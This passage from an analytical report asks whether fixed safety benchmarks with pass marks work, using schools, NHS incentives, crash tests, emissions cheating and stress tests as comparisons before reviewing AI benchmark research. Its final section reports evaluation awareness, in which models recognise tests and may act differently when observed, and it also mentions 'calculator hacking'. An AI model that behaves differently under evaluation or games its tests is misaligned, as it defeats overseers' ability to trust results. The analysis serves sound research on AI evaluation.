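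The benefits are surprising because the test was poor. Pupils took it in tenth grade, but its maths was at roughly an eighth-grade level, and the state published the questions after each exam. Yet pupils in the at-risk schools later completed more maths courses, some of them well beyond the level of the test. These extra courses account statistically for nearly all of the gain in degrees and earnings. Evidently, a crude public test can produce lasting benefits if teaching is the easiest way to get pupils to pass it.

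Every school in the study was subject to the ratings, so the results can't show whether Texas pupils would have been better off without them. The estimates also depend somewhat on how Deming and colleagues calculated each school's risk. With an alternative method, the gains were spread more evenly between weak and strong pupils, but the harm to weak pupils in schools close to the higher rating appeared under both methods.

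### Paying British doctors for quality

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service (NHS) began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Practices earned points for treating and monitoring particular conditions. *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?* reports that clinical points were worth up to £68,750 to an average practice in the scheme's second year, and that the scheme raised doctors' incomes by 25 per cent. These payments gave doctors good reason to put tasks that earned points ahead of other work.

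In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) compared care that carried a financial incentive with care that did not. Both kinds improved substantially between 2001 and 2007 on every indicator they studied. However, they concluded that the gains in incentivised care seemed to have had small detrimental effects on the other care.

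This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to finding displacement, and comparing only the 2001 and 2007 levels of care that earned no payments would have missed it. But the payments began across the country at once, so there was no similar group of practices without the payments for comparison. The result therefore relies on assumptions about how care would have developed without the scheme, and improvement often slows anyway as practices run out of easy gains.

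Later changes to the scheme showed what happened when payments stopped. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used medical records from 2010 to 2017 to examine 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 and 6 that kept them. Recorded quality declined after the payments ended.

Some of that decline may only be a change in record-keeping, because doctors who are no longer paid to give advice may still give it without recording it. But laboratory testing also declined, which suggests that patients' care changed, according to the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*. The six indicators that kept their payments are a useful but imperfect comparison. If doctors moved time from the newly unpaid tasks to the paid ones, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate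 the loss.

Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016 while England continued it. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared the two countries, starting with 979 Scottish practices and 7,921 English ones. Recorded care in Scotland fell behind England's on most of the indicators they studied. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024) reports that, for people with serious mental illness, checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use fell immediately when the payments stopped and rose again when they returned.

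Patients got more of the paid care while the payments lasted. But even after years, the tasks had not become habits that doctors kept up once the payments stopped. Similarly, an AI developer might build a safeguard to meet a requirement and drop it from the next model if the requirement lapses.

### The four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95 per cent. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that managers could lose their jobs over poor results. The target does not measure whether patients get the right treatment, so it seems likely to draw effort away from good care.

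*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the English NHS's system as targets combined with "an element of terror". From 2001 the government also published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or other services (Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, 2006). Bevan and Hood argue that the system rested on the assumptions that the measured part of health care could stand for the whole and that gaming did not matter. They give the example of hospitals that gamed a target by keeping patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in.

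Bevan and Hood give good reasons to distrust the reported waiting times, but a hospital can game a target and still treat patients better. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) looked at deaths as well as waiting times to find out whether patients benefited. An unusual number of patients left the emergency department just before four hours. This kind of cluster, just on the passing side of a mark, is called bunching. They estimated what the pattern of waiting times would have looked like without the cluster to work out how much the target had changed waiting times.

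Gruber and colleagues found that the target cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, perhaps partly to meet the target. Even so, mortality fell by 14 per cent. They accept that the target distorted medical decisions but conclude that it saved lives.

Extra treatment could also have saved those lives, but mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits had fallen most, not in those whose admissions had risen most. In their VoxEU column, the economists describe this evidence as strongly suggestive but not causal. The mortality estimate also depends on correctly estimating what would have happened without the target, because the target applied throughout England and left no untargeted hospitals for comparison. Gaming is an unlikely explanation for the result, since deaths are harder for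 a hospital to disguise than waits.

### Which conditions carry over to AI developers

The Texas results suggest that a pass mark works best when a school is too far below it to reach it by a shortcut, since a school could quietly exempt five pupils from the test but not a hundred. In the worked model, a high pass mark on a weak test had the opposite effect, because the developer could do as much test-specific work as it was willing to pay for.

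AI developers are probably closer to the model on this point. Once a developer has the test questions, training on a thousand of them costs little more than training on fifty. So a regulator shouldn't expect a high pass mark to force real improvement the way it did in the weakest Texas schools, unless the developer cannot see the questions or predict them closely.

An AI developer might do something fairly directly comparable to schools' use of special education by labeling a risky product as research software, or by submitting a cautious version of its model for testing and selling a different one. This would be harder if the requirement covered every version that customers can use and the developer had no say over what counts as one.

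The emergency target worked despite the gaming because a shorter wait seems to be valuable in itself. Some AI benchmarks could also measure behaviour that is valuable in itself, such as refusing to help with weapons. This is less true of an honesty test made up of artificial questions, because users gain little from honest answers to those questions unless the model is also honest in real conversations.

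Displacement also depends on spare capacity. Kenyan teachers could hold extra sessions outside school hours, and British doctors got a large rise in income along with their new tasks, so neither group had to make room for the measured work entirely by cutting other work. A rich AI company may have the money but still be short of experienced researchers. There were small losses in the care that the British scheme didn't pay for, despite its generous new funding, which suggests that money may not prevent displacement altogether.

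Teachers and doctors also had reasons to do unmeasured work, including professional pride and daily contact with the people they served. Many safety researchers care about their work in a similar way. Whether this protects unmeasured safety work depends on how much say the researchers have over budgets and launch dates, which probably varies a good deal between companies.

For everyday harms, a regulator could write new questions in a different format, as in the Kenyan trial's second exam, and track complaints and accidents among users. A pass mark for catastrophic risks would be much harder to judge by its results, because a developer might neglect those risks for years before anything went wrong, and there is no equivalent of the hospital death record to check in the meantime.

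## What happened with cars, banks and information security

Carmakers resemble AI developers more closely than schools or hospitals do. They employ thousands of engineers, know the test well in advance, and can redesign a product to suit it. Two other useful comparisons are America's largest mortgage companies, which had to pass a published test of their finances, and American hospitals, which have had to meet security rules. When those rules fail, the failures later show up as data breaches.

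People often use "gaming" for several problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | What the firm does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Breaks the rules of the test, for example with a product that behaves differently when it detects the test | Independent checks on products in normal use, with serious penalties |
| Narrow optimisation | Follows the rules but improves only what the test measures | A broader or less predictable test |
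| An outdated test | Honestly passes a test that no longer matches the danger | A revised test |

Heavier fines don't stop a firm from optimising narrowly for a test, because doing so breaks no rule. Revising the test does little to prevent cheating if the firm can cheat on the new version too.

### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has crash-tested new vehicles since 1995. It rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor and gives awards to the best. Carmakers can still sell a vehicle with a poor rating, so this is not strictly a fixed-benchmark requirement. The pressure to score well comes from buyers and from the award's value in advertising.

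In the original test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hit a barrier with 40 per cent of its front end. By 2012 nearly every model earned a good rating, but some frontal crashes still killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars. About a quarter of those crashes involved only the front corner, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which only 25 per cent of the front end hits the barrier and the impact largely misses the car's main crash structure. At first about 10 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 per cent a poor one.

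Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. But IIHS had run the test only on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor.

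The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than it had on the driver's side. The difference was 10 inches in the Nissan Rogue, and its door hinge pillar tore off. Both vehicles looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem.

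This was narrow optimisation, and IIHS had partly encouraged it by telling manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. That was a reasonable priority, although more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. Carmakers appear to have left the passenger's side roughly as it was, rather than weakening it to fund the work on the driver's side.

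IIHS also ran the older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of two of the models, including the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Its engineers pointed out that carmakers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash the other side. Nobody else ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides against it. A regulator can give them a similar reason by choosing at random which side to test. Mays reports in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS did this in its roof-strength test, so manufacturers could not know which side it would crush.

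Ford's F-150 pickup shows that a firm can also optimise for the version it expects the tester to choose. IIHS normally tests the best-selling body style, in this case the crew cab. Ford had strengthened the crew cab's front frame but not the smaller extended cab's. When IIHS (2015) tested both, the crew cab earned a good rating and the extended cab a marginal one, with a poor score for structure. Extended cabs made up 43 per cent of 2013-model pickups. Ford added similar parts to the extended cab from the 2016 model year, and IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150* gives it a good rating.

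In 2017 IIHS began to rate the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable result for its top award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars rated earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *On the right side* (2017), and none had a marginal or poor structure. These cars were newer than the SUVs in the earlier study and a different type of vehicle, so the new rating may not fully explain why they did better. By 2023 virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. But some buyers had to wait for a redesign. The Forester, for example, kept its marginal passenger-side result through the 2018 model year.

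### Whether better crash ratings saved lives

In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) used police records to compare ratings with driver deaths in frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for vehicles rated acceptable and 5 per cent for those rated marginal, but the latter was not statistically significant.

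Federal data do not identify small overlap crashes, so the comparison had to include every kind of frontal crash. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably much larger than the comparison shows. A good rating was barely better than an acceptable one. If this pattern is not due to chance, most of the benefit came before vehicles reached the top category.

IIHS employs both of those researchers, so an outside check is useful. Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, studied earlier frontal tests by IIHS and the federal government. They compared different versions of the same vehicle line, which reduces the risk of crediting a car's design for the care of its drivers. Better results were associated with fewer deaths in passenger cars, but not in trucks. Trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates, on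 average, than those with the best, according to VCU News (2007). The same test can therefore track safety well for one kind of product and not at all for another.

*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) makes the largest claim for the programme. It estimates that 48,352 more people would have died between 1999 and 2024 if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. It attributes 24,920 of the lives saved to the original frontal test, about 3,600 to the driver's-side small overlap test and 185 to the passenger's-side version.

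This total depends on what carmakers would have done without the tests. Schumacher and colleagues excluded vehicles without certain safety features to avoid counting the effect of federal rules. They accept that some improvements may still have come from government standards or ratings, and they did not adjust for drivers' ages. Even if the true figure is half as large, it is hard to argue that the programme improved only scores.

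Back-seat passengers benefited less. The original frontal test had no dummy there, and manufacturers put advanced seat belts and airbags in the front but often not in the rear. In vehicles from 2007 onward, a belted passenger in the back faces a 46 per cent higher risk of fatal injury than one in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). When IIHS added a rear dummy in 2022, it tested 15 small SUVs that all had a good rating on the original test. Only two earned a good rating on the new test, and nine earned a poor one.

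By then the original test was outdated. Nearly every car passed it, and it did not cover the back seat, where the danger was now greater. According to IIHS, this was because the front had improved faster, not because the back had become less safe. Carmakers might still have done more for the back seat without the test. Nobody has shown this, though in IIHS's *Rear-seat occupant protection hasn't kept pace with the front*, the institute's president names its own frontal tests as a big reason for the work on front seats.

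### Vehicle emissions

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide rating of the cars each manufacturer sold, to be phased in between 2012 and 2015. No manufacturer met the limit when it was announced. If they had not changed their fleets, they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car, according to *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019).

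The rating came from a laboratory test in which a driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill. Carmakers paid the test centres, and the rules did not expressly forbid modified cars. Carmakers could remove side mirrors, tape over seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds in the test.

Reynaert and Sallee measured the result with fuel-card records from the Netherlands, covering 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers. They compared each car's fuel use on the road with its official rating. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 has a gap of 50 per cent. The average gap was about 12 per cent for the oldest models and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014.

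Between 2006 and 2014, the official fuel consumption of new car models fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km to less than 4. Fuel consumption on the road fell much more slowly, from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. By one estimate, around 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

The limit applied to every manufacturer, so there was no unregulated group for comparison, and the evidence that it caused the gap is mostly timing. National car taxes also began to depend on the same ratings in these years. However, the gap grew for every large brand, and the growth persisted after adjusting for the model, the season and the distance driven. Most of the drivers had company cars and may not drive like other people, but this would affect the trend only if the difference had changed over time.

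Tuning an engine to the test is narrow optimisation, while taping over a car's seams is closer to cheating, because cars aren't sold that way. Vague rules left room for the taping, and the remedy is to specify exactly what condition the test car must be in. An AI regulator would likewise have to require the same settings, extra instructions and filters in the test as in the released product.

Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation*, found that carmakers cut their official emissions ratings by 14 per cent through a mixture of new technology and gaming, with little shift towards smaller cars. The standard missed its emissions target. In Reynaert's economic model, a more realistic test with stronger enforcement would have cost buyers and manufacturers more, but the much larger cuts in emissions would have made it worthwhile.

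Manufacturers therefore gamed the test instead of doing the engineering that an accurate test would have required. This was not displacement, because they probably still adopted more fuel-saving technology than they would have with no limit, though much less than their ratings implied.

Car buyers had little reason to object to gaming. Reynaert and Sallee simulated the car market and found that gaming a strict standard saved manufacturers money, part of which reached buyers as lower prices. Buyers usually benefited overall, even when the ratings fooled them, while the extra emissions harmed the public. In the simulations, a strict standard also roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest. A regulator should not rely on customers to expose a misleading score when the harm falls mainly on other people.

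The Volkswagen scandal involved a different pollutant and deliberate cheating. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test. The cars fully controlled their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, only during a test. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. A tougher limit in the same laboratory would not have exposed the cheating, because the software would have recognised that test too.

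From 2017 the European Union required new diesel and petrol models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, weather and route vary from one drive to the next, so the road test is harder for a car's software to recognise and for manufacturers to tune for. Diesel cars that met the new rules emitted far less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier ones. But the road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide. A car's carbon dioxide rating still comes from a laboratory test, although the EU replaced the old procedure with a more demanding one. The road test therefore dealt directly with the problem exposed by the Volkswagen scandal, but much less directly with the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road.

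### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee investors against default. They need enough capital, or money of their own, to absorb the losses if many borrowers stop paying at once. From 2002 to 2008 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used stress tests to decide how much capital they needed. These were the only such tests in the United States before the financial crisis, according to *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* (Roland, 2015).

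The test used a computer model to simulate how each company's loans would perform through ten years of bad conditions, with severe credit losses and large changes in interest rates. The company had to hold enough capital to survive all ten years, plus 30 per cent for management and operational risks. Both companies kept passing until shortly before September 2008, when the government took control of them to prevent their collapse.

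Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part of the model that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two main faults: OFHEO never updated the model's equations or the numbers in them while the rule was in force, and the fall in house prices used in the test was too mild.

These faults can combine, as in this invented example. Suppose the model, fitted to old loans, predicts that 2 in every 100 borrowers would default in the imagined downturn. Lenders then relax their standards, so the true figure for new loans is 4, and the company holds half the capital it needs. If the real downturn is bad enough to double defaults again, to 8 in 100, the company holds only a quarter of what it needs.

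This can happen without anyone cheating. The test was outdated, and a fine or a surprise inspection would not have helped while OFHEO kept using the same model. OFHEO needed to re-estimate the model as lending changed and to test worse scenarios. The companies kept passing, so OFHEO had little warning from their results that anything was wrong.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) emphasise in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that OFHEO had also published the whole test. A company that knew the formula could look for loans that the model treated as safer than they were, and buy more of them. It would then have been optimising narrowly for a test that was already outdated. But the model's faults could have caused the shortfall even if neither company had tried to exploit them.

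A fixed test is easier for firms to plan for, but because this one did not change, it based the capital requirement on a housing market that no longer existed.

### Security rules for hospitals

American hospitals must protect patients' records and disclose many breaches. Researchers can therefore compare hospitals' compliance measures with the breaches they reported.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared security investments that organisations made before a breach with those they made in response to one. The study followed 2,386 health care organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. It used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the chance of a breach at any given time. Organisations that invested before a breach had fewer security failures,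 and their investments were more cost-effective than those made after one.

However, Kwon and Johnson conclude that early investments improved security less when outside pressure required them than when hospitals made them voluntarily. One plausible reason is that a hospital choosing for itself can start with its weakest point instead of whatever a rule lists. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) add that some hospitals adopt security practices largely for show, which affects how much they benefit from the spending.

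But hospitals that invest voluntarily may also have better managers and more skilled staff, who would get more out of any investment. The comparison cannot fully separate that advantage from the effect of being required to invest. The study also does not show that required spending crowded out voluntary spending.

A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), looked at a rule that resembles a pass mark. Hospitals could receive federal payments if they attested that they met "meaningful use" standards for electronic records, which included security. The study found that hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, perhaps because staff needed time to learn the new systems. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders.

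Breach counts alone are not enough to explain why protection against outsiders stopped improving. A hospital might have falsely attested that it met the standards, done only what they listed, or met them fully while attackers changed their methods. An auditor would have to inspect the hospital's systems to find out whether the right response was a penalty, broader standards or newer ones.

Kwon and Johnson (2013) analyzed data from 243 hospitals in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* and found that compliance reduced breaches at hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect at hospitals with mature ones. This fits the expectation that a fixed benchmark does the most good at the least careful firms.

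## Checking whether the benchmark measures the safety that matters

Researchers were eventually able to compare crash ratings with deaths, and hospital security rules with data breaches. Someone choosing an AI benchmark usually has to decide before such outcome data exist. In the worked model, the decision depends on how closely the score tracks safety. Nobody can learn this directly from a benchmark, but a few checks can show whether the score is likely to track safety poorly.

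### Scores that rise with general capability

If stronger models always score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer can reach the pass mark by training a stronger model and doing no safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety, and it gives a method for finding the benchmarks that allow this.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, so a single score per model loses fairly little information.

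For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then compared the models' safety ranking with their capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and they treated anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
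|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Answering without stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Answering without stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
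| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. This is hard to guess from a benchmark's name. In one half of the bias benchmark BBQ, the passage contains the answer, so the questions mostly test reading. BBQ's designers included those questions for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported the results as a safety measure. The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. When Ren and colleagues scored calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same questions, one score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other 0.20.

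A pass mark on TruthfulQA would probably displace very little investment in safety, because leading developers would pass without trying. It would also add very little, and most of the burden would fall on developers of small models. A pass mark on WMDP would demand more of developers as their models got stronger, because each stronger model would start further below the mark and its developer would have to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge.

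A score with a high correlation is still meaningful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on other problems. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test scored by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer research supports the main claim for some kinds of benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more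 capable models tended to do worse. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were exceptions.

Benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. Desai and colleagues caution that this may be because "bias" or "refusal" covers several different things. But whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a subject. A rule that asked for "a recognised bias benchmark" would therefore let each developer pick the one on which its model did best.

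### Scores that a useless model could earn

Another quick check is to score a model that gives the same answer to every request. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test that contains only dangerous requests.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious case in R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 per cent of its warnings are correct because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. If the main score were instead the average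 of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records, always answering "unsafe" would score only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Part of the reason may be that a weak agent often fails at a harmful task even when it tries. A developer that met a safety requirement based on AgentHarm could then fail it after making the agent more competent, even if the agent was no more willing to do harm.

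The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones also appears in a much larger sample. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used a method from educational testing to estimate the abilities behind them. A single safety ability explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models. Three abilities explained 77 per cent: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well on two of the main refusal tests tended to do badly on a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

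A pass mark on refusal alone therefore gives a developer a reason to make its model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Adding a pass mark for answering harmless requests would remove most of that reason, but it would not cover truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to strictness.

These comparisons need a good number of models. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to trade off strongly against safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative. Desai and colleagues published the outputs and scores of all 53 models, so a regulator would only need to run its own benchmark on some of them, which would avoid much of the expense of a large sample.

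### Scores and harm

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks in their review, or 79 per cent, rely mainly or entirely on binary results, such as whether the model refused. Engineers who assess the safety of other technologies estimate both how often a failure will happen and how bad it will be, but a pass rate provides neither estimate. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity include a principled reason for their grades.

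To show why frequency matters, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those about hate or toxicity. In a public collection of conversations, about 500 requests in a million concerned self-harm and about 1,400 concerned hate or toxicity. The model would therefore answer about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hate or toxicity requests per million. That is a sixfold difference in bad answers, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

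Weighting failures by severity can reverse the order again. If a regulator judged one answer about self-harm to be as bad as ten hateful ones, self-harm would be the larger problem, 110 to 69. The calculation also assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the ones in the test, which may well be wrong. Even so, it makes the regulator's judgments visible. With a single pass rate, a developer that needs five more points will work on whichever failures are easiest to fix.

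Most benchmarks also report a score without an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the pass mark is 95 per cent on 1,000 questions drawn at random from a large bank, and a model would refuse 94 per cent of the whole bank. The model has about a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer can test it ten times, with fresh questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is about two in three. A rule with a pass mark therefore needs to limit retries or require a margin above the mark.

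Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, and only two test for unforeseen dangers. Whoever writes the requirement will usually have to list the omissions themselves. That list also helps show which safety work the requirement may displace, because work on the omitted risks cannot raise the score.

### Predicting behaviour after release

A benchmark can contain serious, well-chosen requests and still fail to predict what a model does once people use it. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that safety benchmarks in general have this problem and that regulators should stop relying on them.

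They contrast AI models with cars. Engineers know how factors such as a car's speed and construction cause damage, so they can infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, whose answers depend on billions of learned correlations. So nobody knows which changes to a request will matter, and nobody can infer an upper limit on the risk in daily use from a good score.

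To test how fragile the scores are, Stanovsky and colleagues wrote each of 160 dangerous requests in 20 ways, changing only the formatting and the surrounding instructions, for example by putting capital letters in lower case. They gave every version to 11 openly available models. For most models, scores on the best and worst versions differed by at least 5 percentage points, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. Some models refused a request for methods of suicide in one format and answered it in another.

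Some gap between the best and worst of 20 versions would appear by chance. The experiment's statistical tests found reliable differences in about a quarter of the pairs compared. The experiment is still a strong reason to distrust small differences around a pass mark, and to test every request in several formats. It is a weaker reason to distrust large differences, because a 20-point swing will not bring a model that refuses 60 per cent of dangerous requests to 95 per cent.

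A failed test can therefore be informative even when a pass guarantees nothing. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent during a test, we know that it can and sometimes will, whereas a refusal shows only that it refused those requests in that form. The reply supports using a benchmark to keep out the worst models, but not treating a pass as proof of safety.

Crash tests are imperfect too, as the Toyota RAV4's weaker passenger side showed. Their ratings became credible because researchers compared them with deaths in real crashes. An AI benchmark could become credible if researchers compared its scores with real harm, even without a full theory of how models work.

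OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate in real use, which they measured with the same method after release. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

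They also made forecasts from a more traditional test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half. Forecasts from the difficult prompts were right about whether it would rise or fall in 7 of those cases, about as often as a coin toss, while forecasts from the replayed conversations were right in 12.

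Thirteen cases is a small number, and the better method also made large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that worked differently.

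The result counts against using difficult prompts to predict how a model will behave in use, and most refusal benchmarks consist of such prompts. They may still be the best way to find serious failures that seldom appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. But *Beyond Benchmarks* goes too far in treating all testing before release as uninformative. OpenAI also says that when it built tests from real incidents with a long-running agent, improving scores on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Before adopting a benchmark, a regulator could run it on several models already on the market and check whether the models that score better have caused fewer problems.

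### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a laboratory test, but AI models increasingly recognise tests without anyone intending it, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a passing score may not reflect how it behaves in use.

Recent measurements of whether models recognise tests come mostly from developers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Its answers disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so reading a model's answers will miss most cases. Anthropic now also examines the model's internal activity. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of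 its audits of Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). OpenAI likewise reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

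The laboratories count different things, so their figures are not comparable. The figures also don't measure how much the awareness changes a score. Cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing the 43 per cent figure without estimating the size or even the direction of the effect.

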